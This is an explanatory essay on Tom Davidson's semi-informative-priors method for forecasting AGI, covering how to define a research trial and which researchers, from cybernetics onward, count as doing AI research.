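# What Counts as AI Research When Estimating Effort Toward AGI

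## How a count of research effort becomes a probability of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued something like it since the 1950s. To forecast its arrival, people have used evidence such as surveys of experts and estimates of the computing power it might need. Forecasters can also start from the effort already spent and ask how far decades of failure should lower the odds of success in the next decade or two.

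The method requires an estimate of past effort, often in researcher-years (one researcher working for one year), which depends on whose work counts as AI research. Today's systems draw on statistics, control theory, speech recognition and chip design, but most people in those fields were not trying to build a general intelligence. How much the choice of whom to count matters depends on the calculation that turns the estimate into a probability.

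Tom Davidson (2021) worked out that arithmetic in detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 except for one short message a year. Each message gives the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers, and adds that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

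The isolated person cannot judge how close the field has come, but knows roughly how long ambitious research projects tend to take and how much effort has failed to produce AGI. Failure after a century of work by a million people would be much stronger evidence that AGI is hard than failure after a year of work by ten people. To calculate how strong the evidence is, Davidson divides the effort into trials. Each trial is a fixed amount of effort, treated as one chance of producing AGI, and every trial has the same unknown probability of success.

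### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to learn from a run of failures comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's sunrise problem. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has some constant chance of rising each day, and that before any observation every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls these a virtual success and a virtual failure.

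Every trial for AGI so far has failed. He takes 1956 as the starting year because most accounts date the field from that year's meeting at Dartmouth College, whose organisers proposed to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. If each calendar year is a trial, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. Adding the virtual pair gives one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is about 20%.

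Davidson rejects this figure, mainly because of what the rule implies about 1956. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success, so someone applying it at Dartmouth would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Large research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Starting with a forecast that is far too optimistic also leaves the estimate too high after 64 failures, because only those failures lower it.

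The rule also gives different answers from the same facts depending on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 99% with one-month trials, 91% with one-year trials and 83% with two-year trials. The answers differ because the rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success however long it lasts.

### The first-trial probability and the working formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating but lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial, instead of fixing it at one half. If this probability is written as 1/G, a larger G means a harder problem, and Laplace's rule is the case G = 2.

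The forecaster must also choose the number of virtual successes, which determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/G, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures, with v virtual successes, is 1/(G + n/v). For example, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years have passed without success. The chance for the next year is then 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1100 much too large and the drop to 1/110 much too small. He prefers between one half and one virtual success, and uses one for most of his calculations. He presents this choice as a judgement about which update looks sensible.

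One virtual success also makes the mathematics short. The chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(G + n), so the chance that it fails is (G + n − 1)/(G + n). The trial after that fails with probability (G + n)/(G + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance that the next m trials all fail is then (G + n − 1)/(G + n + m − 1), and subtracting this from 1 gives the working formula:

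P(AGI within the next m trials) = m / (G + n + m − 1)

The trial count, n, is the number of trials that have passed since the starting year without producing AGI. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson settles on a first-trial probability of 1/300. With G = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches the figure in his report.

When n is zero, the chance of success reaches one half after G − 1 trials. Choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore amounts to saying, in 1956, that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years and a 25% chance of arriving within a century. The size of the trial no longer matters either, provided that G changes with it. If a trial is a month instead of a year, G becomes about 3,600, there are 768 past trials and 192 coming ones, and the answer is still 4.2%.

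When G is large, the years of failure also change the estimate very little. Sixty-four failed years reduce the chance for the next year from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce it from 1/2 to 1/66. A person who starts out thinking that AGI will probably take centuries should not be surprised by 64 years without it. Davidson concludes from this that, in his framework, the record of failure cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036, although it is a common argument for scepticism. A probability that low has to come mostly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

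### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input and has the weakest support. Davidson looks at groups of past projects or events that resemble AGI in some respect and asks what first-trial probability each would suggest.

He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successful research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowers the estimate because the list leaves out projects that failed. This gives a 25% chance of success within a century, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading of the same history gives 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer, and if there have been two, he puts the first-trial probability for AGI below 1/130. He also considers notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians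 resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, though he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. As a check, he notes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If each had a first-trial probability above 1/100, there would be more breakthroughs per decade than he expects.

He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, choosing 1/300 if he must pick a single value. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300.

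### What kind of number this is

The result is a prior from 2021, a starting point for belief before other evidence comes in, not a current forecast. Davidson deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, expert opinion, trends in performance, and any estimate of what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come. A reader in 2026 who knows something about those matters has evidence that the method offers no way to include.

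In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The estimate blends trials measured in calendar years, number of researchers, and computing power, and it sets aside an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if no AGI existed by the end of 2025. Much of that fall comes from having fewer years left before 2036. Coefficient Giving's copy of the report now carries a note that some of the content may be outdated.

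The simple model assumes a constant chance of success per trial, which is implausible because later work builds on earlier work, so AGI could not have appeared as easily in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, holding the chance of success within the first century fixed so that only the timing changed. The chance in the early years dropped sharply, but after a few decades these versions agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% in the simple model, 5.4% with two required achievements, and 6.9% with a hundred.

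This reply works only if the forecaster claims not to know how many achievements remain. In a separate calculation, he used Laplace's one half for each achievement and assumed that a known number were still missing after 64 years. One missing achievement gives the familiar 20%, two give 4%, and three give 0.8%. So assuming a constant chance does little to distort the isolated person's forecast, but it could badly distort the forecast of anyone confident that several separate breakthroughs remain.

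### Counting researchers instead of years

If each calendar year counts as one trial, a year in which ten people worked on AI counts as much as a year in which a hundred thousand did. To account for the size of the field, Davidson considers three ways of defining a trial by research labour.

The most literal definition of a trial is one researcher-year, or one researcher working for one year. Doubling the staff doubles the number of trials, with no allowance for people duplicating each other's work or for ideas becoming harder to find. He rejects this definition because it gives implausible results when a field grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative effort (all researcher-years to date) grows by 11% a year. If n researcher-years have failed, the next year adds 0.11n more, and the working formula gives a chance of 0.11n/(G + 1.11n − 1) for that year. Once n is large compared with G,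 this settles at 0.11/1.11, or about 10%, so even after a thousand years of failure the forecaster would still give AGI a 10% chance of arriving the next year. A forecaster using this definition in 1956 would also put most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, which assumes far more knowledge of the difficulty than anyone had.

The yearly-staff trial is a 1% rise in the number of researchers working within a given year. The count restarts each year, and the number of trials in a year grows with the logarithm of its staff. Counting up from a single researcher, a year with 1,000 researchers contains about 694 trials and a year with 2,000 contains about 764. Adding researchers within a year therefore brings diminishing returns, but work done in earlier years does not make later work less productive. Davidson thinks this definition produces plausible-looking results, but he objects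 that it does not follow in any simple way from what economists know about research.

He prefers to define a trial as a 1% rise in cumulative effort. The next trial takes ten researcher-years in a field that has already had 1,000, and 10,000 in a field that has had a million. Returns to effort therefore diminish both within a year and from one year to the next. If the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate, each year contains the same number of trials, so this definition works like the calendar-year one, except that the number of trials per year depends on how fast the field grows.

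His main reason for the preference is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of technology, here AI, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas.

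The preference for cumulative effort follows from two assumptions. The first is that φ is less than 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that technology grows at a percentage rate of δ · L · A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, this rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant percentage rate, so φ must be less than 1.

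With φ below 1, the equation has a simple solution. Move the A terms to one side and add up over time, and the sum of L over all past years becomes cumulative effort, R. The result is

A = k · R^(1/(1−φ))

where k is a constant. Raising R by 1% therefore always raises A by the same percentage, whatever the size of R. If φ is 0.5, for example, a 1% rise in cumulative effort raises the level of technology by 2.01%.

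The second assumption is that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. Together, the two assumptions imply that each 1% rise in R is equally likely to produce AGI, as the framework requires of trials.

Decades of economic data support the first assumption, but much less data supports the second. Davidson says that the second is not trivial, and that one could instead give the same chance to each equal absolute step in A. He rejects that alternative partly because it would make each successive 1% of progress more likely than the last to produce AGI, which conflicts with his impression that striking breakthroughs do not become more frequent in this way. It would also confine the likely amount of effort to one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he does not think anyone can be so sure. These reasons are reasonable for someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty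 of AGI, but a forecaster with a firmer view of the effort required would have reason to drop the assumption, and would then have to drop the cumulative-effort trial too.

He also admits that the definition gives no extra weight to research spread out over time, although a thousand people working for one year may achieve less than ten people working for a hundred years. He adds that a field that suddenly attracts many new researchers has probably made good progress lately, and none of the three definitions takes this into account.

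### The trial count

Under the cumulative-effort definition, n trials multiply cumulative effort by 1.01 n times over. So (effort now)/(effort at start) = 1.01^n, and taking logarithms gives the trial count:

n = ln(effort now / effort at start) / ln(1.01)

The trial count depends on the ratio between the starting and ending amounts of cumulative effort, not on the total. A doubling counts as about 70 trials and a tenfold rise as 231. A hundredfold rise counts as 463, whether the field went from 100 researcher-years to 10,000 or from 10,000 to a million.

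The starting effort cannot be zero, because growth from zero to any positive amount would contain infinitely many 1% increases. Davidson avoids this by assuming that research was already growing steadily when the count began, so a small stock of researcher-years existed before 1956. The size of that stock depends on the starting year and on who counts as an AI researcher before the field had a name.

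The first-trial probability also needs converting, because 1/300 was a judgement about calendar years. Davidson reasons that the judgement was about an ordinary research field, and that such a field grows at about 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. At that rate, a year contains about 4.2 cumulative-effort trials, so G rises from 300 to roughly 1,270.

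AI has grown faster than that. His preferred evidence is the AI Index, an annual statistical report, whose 2019 edition found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. He takes 11% as the growth rate of researcher-years, which gives about 10.5 trials a year. That makes 671 failures by the end of 2020 and another 168 trials by the end of 2036. The working formula then gives 168/(1,270 + 671 + 167), or about 8%. The years from 2021 to 2036 contain two and a half times as many trials as they would in an ordinary field, but the probability rises only from 4.2% to 8%, partly because faster growth also means more past failures.

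## Rules for deciding what counts as AI research

The trial count depends on the factor by which cumulative effort has grown, and therefore on whose work a forecaster includes in the starting and present totals. The forecaster has to draw a boundary between work that counts as AI research and work that does not. Under the purpose rule, work counts if its authors were trying to build general machine intelligence. Under the label rule, it counts if people called it artificial intelligence at the time. Under the ancestry rule, it counts if today's AI systems use its results, whatever anyone called it. A forecaster can also give partial credit by counting a stated fraction of a field's effort.

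A hypothetical engineer in 1975 works on making a computer take dictation. She is employed by a computer company and publishes in acoustics and signal processing journals. When two words sound alike, her program chooses between them by estimating, from a large body of text, which is more likely to come next. She has no interest in building a general intelligence.

Her year of work counts as zero under both the purpose rule and the label rule, although the same program would count in full under the label rule if it had been written in a university's AI laboratory. Under the ancestry rule it counts as a whole researcher-year, because today's large language models also work by predicting the next piece of text, an approach with roots in work like hers. With partial credit, it counts as whatever fraction the forecaster chooses, perhaps 0.2.

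Suppose a colleague works in symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logical symbols and was the dominant approach from the late 1950s to the 1980s. He is writing a program meant to reason about any subject. He counts under the purpose and label rules but hardly at all under the ancestry rule, since today's leading systems learn from data and owe little to programs like his. Together, the two researchers add about one researcher-year under each rule, but it is mostly hers under the ancestry rule and mostly his under the other two. Counts with the same total can therefore include different people.

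### Work that was an attempt

The main argument for the purpose rule is that the word "trial" suggests an attempt. Decades without AGI are evidence about its difficulty only to the extent that people were trying to build it. The rule also suits the comparison behind Davidson's first-trial probability, since he gives most weight to technologies that a field was explicitly trying to build.

A rule based on purpose must specify whose purpose matters. A student in the 1960s might have cared only about chess while working for a professor who wanted to build a thinking machine. Davidson describes AGI as one of the field's central aims since it began. If the field's aim is enough, everyone in the field counts, and the purpose rule becomes the same as the label rule.

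The rule gives a very different history when applied to individual projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) states that AGI was at first a primary goal of AI research, but that its difficulty led most of the field towards narrower and more immediately practical work. If so, a project-by-project count would include much of the small early field and only a small fraction of the large later one. The count would grow more slowly than AI as a whole for several decades, and so contain fewer trials.

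### Projects that declare AGI as their goal

The strictest version of the purpose rule counts only projects that declare AGI as their goal. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to find every active AGI project in 2017. The institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* reports that he found 45 projects in 30 countries and describes this total as a lower bound.

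Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five full-time staff or fewer, 23 had about 5 to 15, 13 had about 15 to 30, and two had about 30 to 50. If those bands are taken literally, these 68 projects employed roughly 400 to 1,000 people, but this is a rough figure because the bands also reflect funding and publications. The other four were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, and the largest had teams of more than 100. A strict count for 2020 would therefore probably come to between several hundred and a few thousand researcher-years.

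Even this count depends on more than stated aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues included projects whose developers said they were working on AGI, but also projects building something that others would consider AGI or human-level intelligence. They left out 39 projects whose developers claimed to be working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, and suggest that some may have used the term to attract attention. A count based only on stated aims would include all 39.

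Their more important exclusion was of projects that worked only on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), unless those projects said they were trying to build AGI. They did this partly because deep learning would otherwise dominate the results. They searched seven large technology companies carefully, including Amazon, Apple and Intel, and found no AGI project at any of them. They also left out Google Brain, a research group at Google, because it concentrated on narrow AI. But researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google had introduced the transformer in 2017, the network design that now underlies most large language models. The strict rule therefore leaves out one of the research groups that did most to shape today's systems.

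No later survey seems to have repeated the exercise, and the 2020 total is a poor guide to the present. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, cites statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as evidence that leading developers describe AGI as their goal. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a fringe idea that became a rallying cry for the leading laboratories. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues call AGI a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

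These sources do not give the number of projects or staff, and they do not settle every case. The Keep the Future Human website has a list of companies, compiled when GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's newest model. According to the list, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI. He talks instead about "powerful AI", which the list treats as roughly equivalent, and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. *From Principles to Rules* includes Anthropic among the companies pursuing AGI. Whether Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, passes the strict test therefore depends on how much weight a forecaster gives to Amodei's choice of term.

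A company's announcement that it is pursuing AGI can also distort the trial count. Suppose the strict total is 5,000 researcher-years, and a company with 1,000 AI researchers makes such an announcement. Over the next year its staff add 20% to cumulative effort, which counts as 18 trials, although they may be doing the same work as before. Something similar happened at Meta. In 2020 its only entry on the list was CommAI, a project within its AI research group. After Zuckerberg announced that Meta was pursuing AGI, a forecaster could argue for adding most of the company's AI staff.

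### Work that went by the name

The label rule is the easiest to apply, because conferences, journals, university departments and publication databases all record the label. A forecaster who uses it does not have to guess researchers' motives or know which ideas would succeed. It also matches what Davidson's isolated forecaster might plausibly be told, which is the number of people working in a field called AI. Davidson's own figure of 11% annual growth is based on a label count.

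Counting whatever researchers label as AI is unreliable because the label has never had a fixed meaning. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) notes that ideas of what AI is change over time and that experts disagree most at the field's edges. It compared three computerised methods of identifying AI papers from the 2010s, and all three agreed on only 18.8% of the articles. Researchers also have reasons to adopt the label when it attracts money and drop it when it is out of favour, so the total can rise or fall while the work stays the same.

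The label rule's "at the time" condition is also hard to apply with a modern database. A classifier trained on what present-day researchers call AI might well pick out the speech engineer's 1975 papers, although neither she nor her editors would have used the term. A count made this way appears to follow the label rule but partly applies the ancestry rule.

### Work that today's systems use

The argument for the ancestry rule comes from the model of research behind Davidson's preferred definition of a trial. In that model, researchers add to a stock of technology, and the equation doesn't include their goals. If the speech engineer's methods raised the level of AI technology, her year of work belongs in the total as much as a year spent trying to build a thinking machine. Leaving it out would also understate the work it took to bring AI to its present level.

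The same equation, however, gives a reason to reject the rule in its simple form. The labour term, L, includes everyone looking for improvements, even those who find nothing, and the constant δ reflects the average return across successes and failures. Counting only successful researchers therefore makes research look more productive than it was. The model supports a wider rule that counts anyone whose work had a fair chance of improving the technology, whether or not it did.

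A more serious objection is that the ancestry rule depends on hindsight. Davidson describes his method as an outside view, which draws on comparable cases but not on specific plans for building AGI. To apply the ancestry rule, someone would have to tell his isolated forecaster which methods today's systems use. A total that leaves out most of symbolic AI and includes statisticians and speech engineers reveals a good deal about which approaches worked, and the exercise was meant to estimate a probability before taking that evidence into account.

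An ancestry count would also depend on when it was made. In 1985 many of the best-known commercial AI programs were expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. A count made that year would have given symbolic AI most of the credit and neural networks very little. A count made now would do the opposite, even though the work of the 1960s has not changed. Today's count is not final either, because AGI may eventually come from methods that current systems do not use.

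The rule also excludes lines of research that failed, even when they were real attempts at AGI. The general reasoning program of 1975 was one such attempt. A method that forecasts AGI from past failures should count the work on it.

When each trial is a 1% rise in cumulative effort, excluding abandoned approaches can increase the number of failed trials and so lower the estimated probability of AGI. Suppose a field had accumulated 1,000 researcher-years by 1960 and 100,000 by 2020, and that an approach since abandoned accounted for 800 of the first total and 20,000 of the second. The whole field grew a hundredfold, which is 463 trials. Without the abandoned approach, it grew from 200 to 80,000, or four hundredfold, which is 602 trials. The exclusion adds 139 failed trials because the abandoned approach made up 80% of the starting total but only 20% of the final one.

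One reply to the hindsight objection is that every boundary involves some hindsight. People chose 1956 as the beginning of AI after they knew that the Dartmouth meeting had given the field its name, and nobody in 1956 could have been sure the name would last. This is true, but some boundaries involve more hindsight than others. Knowing that a field called AI came to exist is much less hindsight than knowing which of its methods succeeded.

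Another reply is that no real forecaster is isolated. Someone making a forecast in 2026 knows that neural networks have done very well and has no good reason to pretend otherwise. I think this reply justifies using the ancestry rule in some forecasts, but the result is no longer the kind of prior that Davidson set out to calculate. Using the rule this way also risks counting the same evidence twice, because the forecaster might use the success of neural networks to decide whose effort counts, and then again to raise the probability because progress has been so fast.

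A third option is to revise the rule. A forecaster could count everyone who was trying to build AGI as well as everyone whose results turned out to be useful. This would include the failed attempts but still depend on knowing what worked. It would be better to count work that a well-informed person at the time would have expected to help. In 1975 this would have included the general reasoning program, and probably the speech engineer's work, since a machine that can do what people do must be able to understand speech. This version requires no knowledge of later events and fits the model of research. However, someone has to judge what well-informed people would have expected half a century ago, and no database records that.

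### Counting a fraction

Partial credit avoids an all-or-nothing choice for fields on the border. The fraction of credit could mean at least three things: the share of an engineer's time spent on problems relevant to AGI, the forecaster's confidence that her work belongs in the count at all, or the amount that a year of her work added to AI technology compared with a year of an AI researcher's work. The same engineer might score 0.5 on one of these and 0.05 on another, so a fraction is close to arbitrary unless its meaning is stated.

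The choice of fraction often matters less than one would expect, because the trial count depends on proportional growth in cumulative researcher-years. Suppose AI in the narrow sense grew from 1,000 cumulative researcher-years to 100,000, while a larger neighbouring field grew from 10,000 to 200,000. The trial count is 463 with no credit for the neighbouring field, 411 with 10% credit, and 332 with full credit. Raising the credit from 10% to 100% increases the present total from 120,000 to 300,000 but reduces the trial count by only about a fifth. If the two fields had grown at the same rate, the fraction would have made no difference.

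### Drawing the same boundary around other fields

A forecaster who compares AI with other fields needs to use the same rule for all of them. Davidson based the first-trial probability on the record of other ambitious projects, and that record also depends on where each project begins and ends. If a history of powered flight starts with the first serious attempts to build a flying machine, it leaves out the earlier work on engines and materials that made those attempts possible. A history of AI compared with it should then leave out the earlier work on statistics. Including the earlier work for both would also be consistent, but the projects would then appear to have taken longer, so the first-trial probability would have to be lower.

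The calculation that gave 8% does not quite meet this requirement. The 1/300 figure follows a purpose rule, since it comes from fields that were explicitly trying to build something. The 4.3% growth rate, which converts 1/300 into a probability per trial, covers American researchers in general, regardless of purpose. The 11% growth rate for AI comes from papers labeled as AI. Each choice is reasonable given the available data, but the calculation compares three groups of people defined in different ways.

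Economists face the same problem when they measure research in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries, with examples that include corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields. Anyone measuring the effort behind corn yields has to decide whether to count only plant breeders, who improve the seed, or also the scientists who develop weedkillers and pesticides. Counting only breeders suits a study of how hard it is to improve seed, while the broader count suits a study of how hard it is to get more corn from an acre. The corresponding choice for AI is whether to count only the people who design learning methods or also those who work on the chips and data that the methods need.

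Narrow and broad counts of researchers can give very different results. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, fell 11-fold on a narrow count and 26-fold on a broad one, after adjusting both for companies that do many kinds of research. Both figures use the same rate of chip improvement, so the difference comes entirely from whom they counted. These figures imply that research effort grew by about 5.6% a year on the narrow count and 7.6% on the broad one.

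A difference of that size would change the AGI forecast. Suppose the forecast used chip research, instead of American research as a whole, as its model of an ordinary field. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year would then convert to roughly 1/1,700 per trial if chip research were counted narrowly and 1/2,250 if it were counted broadly. With the AI figures unchanged, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 6.6% with the narrow count and 5.4% with the broad one. A forecaster who counted AI narrowly but chip research broadly would get an estimate 1.2 percentage points too low because the counts didn't match.

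## Cybernetics and the choice of a starting year

Cybernetics was the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves and communicate. Most of its best-known Western work appeared before 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting. A forecaster who counts that work as AI research must therefore decide how many people to add and whether to start counting failures to build AGI from an earlier year.

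The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics its name in a 1948 book. His main idea was feedback, in which a system compares its present state with a target and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Wiener thought feedback also explained purposeful behaviour in animals, such as a person reaching for a glass.

Five years earlier, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published a simplified model of the nerve cell. At each moment, their neuron fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a fixed threshold and no inhibitory input is active, and otherwise stays silent. With two inputs, a threshold of two makes the neuron compute "A and B", and a threshold of one makes it compute "A or B". Inhibitory inputs make it possible to compute "not". Networks of these neurons can therefore evaluate any formula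 built from these three operations. The designer had to choose every connection, because the 1943 model could not learn from experience, an ability that later neural-network researchers added.

Other cyberneticians built machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had a device called the homeostat working by March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives. It had four linked units that disturbed one another. A unit pushed outside its permitted range switched at random to a different wiring, and kept switching until the whole machine settled down.

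The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, with analogue circuits for nervous systems. Husbands and Holland (2008), in *The Ratio Club*, call them the first autonomous mobile robots and the first to be used explicitly to study ideas about brain function. Walter wanted to understand brains, so the purpose rule might well exclude him, although a modern reader would probably consider his tortoises early AI.

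The field's main meetings were ten conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held between 1946 and 1953, with McCulloch as chairman. *The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists who came and what they discussed. The meetings first took the title "Cybernetics" at the seventh, in 1950, and Wiener attended none after that. Besides mathematicians and engineers, the participants included anthropologists, psychoanalysts, a philosopher and a literary critic.

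The society also reproduces the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's classification of the discussions, which has 54 items. The largest group, with 17, concerned a logical machine as a model of both the brain and the computer. Another 11 were about human and social communication, seven about neurosis and mental illness, and at most five about robots. A forecaster who gave partial credit by subject could justify 9% by counting only the robot discussions, or 61% by also counting those on logical machines, analogies between organisms and machines, and information theory.

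### How Dartmouth set itself apart

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month, ten-man study of artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for the following summer (McCarthy et al., 1955). McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth, Rochester worked at IBM, and Shannon had founded information theory. The four wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

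McCarthy later wrote, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the sociology of the field, that he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. Its concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

McCarthy gives the other reason in a short memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume that appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. He wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" when he named the summer study.

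McCarthy says he wrote his memoir from memory alone, and he had taken part in the rivalry it describes. His complaint about analogue feedback fits Wiener better than it fits the Macy conferences as a whole. McCulloch and Pitts argued there for a digital, logical account of the brain, and the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard repeatedly objected that the brain was more analogue than digital.

A clearer difference was in method. In the review, McCarthy says the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the way to machine intelligence. He says Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and the computer pioneer John von Neumann did not think in those terms. He acknowledges that Alan Turing had made the point in 1950, but the early AI researchers he later asked said they had not read Turing's paper at the time.

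Cybernetics and early AI shared people. Shannon attended three of the Macy conferences before the Dartmouth summer. An attendance list from the notes of Dartmouth participant Ray Solomonoff, reproduced in Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop*, includes Ashby, McCulloch and the Macy regular Julian Bigelow. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, a guest at the 1950 Macy conference, later ran the office at the US Defense Department's research agency that provided much of the early funding for American AI. Minsky told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him, but that Wiener and von Neumann had not. The historian Ronald Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) draws on unpublished archives, and its abstract describes the relationships among the three fields as complex. Starting the count in 1956 because of the field's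 name would therefore leave out part of several researchers' careers.

### How many people worked on it before 1956

The best available evidence of how many people were involved in cybernetics is lists of names. The ten Macy conferences had 70 core members and guests in total. Britain had a smaller counterpart, the Ratio Club, a dining club that met regularly from 1949 to 1955 and admitted no professors. Husbands and Holland name its 21 members, including Turing, Ashby and Walter. Four people appear on both lists, so the two lists contain 87 different people.

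Turning names into researcher-years requires a guess about how much time each person gave to the subject. If all 87 spent half their working time on cybernetics for the ten years from 1946 to 1955, the total is 435 researcher-years, or about 220 if they spent a quarter of their time. Attendance alone is a poor measure of effort, since ten conferences of two or three days, with about 25 people at each, add up to only about two researcher-years.

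The lists include people who had little to do with the field, such as the biologist Max Delbrück, who came to one Macy conference and later called it vacuous. They leave out assistants and students, as well as several people McCarthy remembers working on machine intelligence before Dartmouth, including Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, and McCarthy himself. A few hundred researcher-years is probably about right for a broad count, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

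The purpose rule gives a much smaller number. Husbands and Holland report that many members of the Ratio Club wanted to develop brain-like devices, whether to test theories about real brains, to create machine intelligence, or both. On a generous reading, about a dozen of the 87 were trying to make machines think: Turing, Ashby, Walter, the mathematician Jack Good, the physicist Donald MacKay, Albert Uttley of the British radar establishment, and perhaps half a dozen Americans such as McCulloch, Pitts, Shannon and von Neumann. If each worked on this half time for ten years, they contributed about 60 researcher-years.

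McCarthy would have counted even fewer. In the 1987 memoir, he dates the first continuous work on AI with computers to Newell and Simon in 1954 and says Newell deserves to be called the first professional in computer-based AI. Others had written papers, but not as their full-time job. Counting only full-time work on AI with computers would leave a handful of researcher-years before 1956.

Under the label rule, the total before August 1955 is zero, because nobody has found an earlier use of the name "artificial intelligence", although McCarthy vaguely remembered having heard it somewhere. Applied strictly, the rule also omits Newell and Simon's work for some years after 1956 because they kept calling it "complex information processing", even though by McCarthy's account they had been doing AI the longest.

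The ancestry rule counts more of cybernetics as AI research. The statistician Michael Jordan, in a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, argues that Wiener's agenda now dominates the field McCarthy named artificial intelligence, though he expects this to be temporary. Jordan associates that agenda with statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, and McCarthy's with logic. Today's neural networks also descend from the McCulloch and Pitts neuron. The rule would still exclude much of the psychiatry and anthropology at the Macy conferences.

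These totals need to be compared with the effort of the small group with which histories of AI usually begin. The ten-man study would have amounted to 1.7 researcher-years if all ten had stayed for two months, but according to McCarthy, most participants came for short periods that did not all overlap, and there was no real joint work. If ten people had instead worked on AI for all of 1956, they would have contributed ten researcher-years. Davidson assumes that effort was already growing steadily at 11% a year, so those ten researcher-years would be 11% of all the work done before them, which implies about 90 researcher-years of earlier work.

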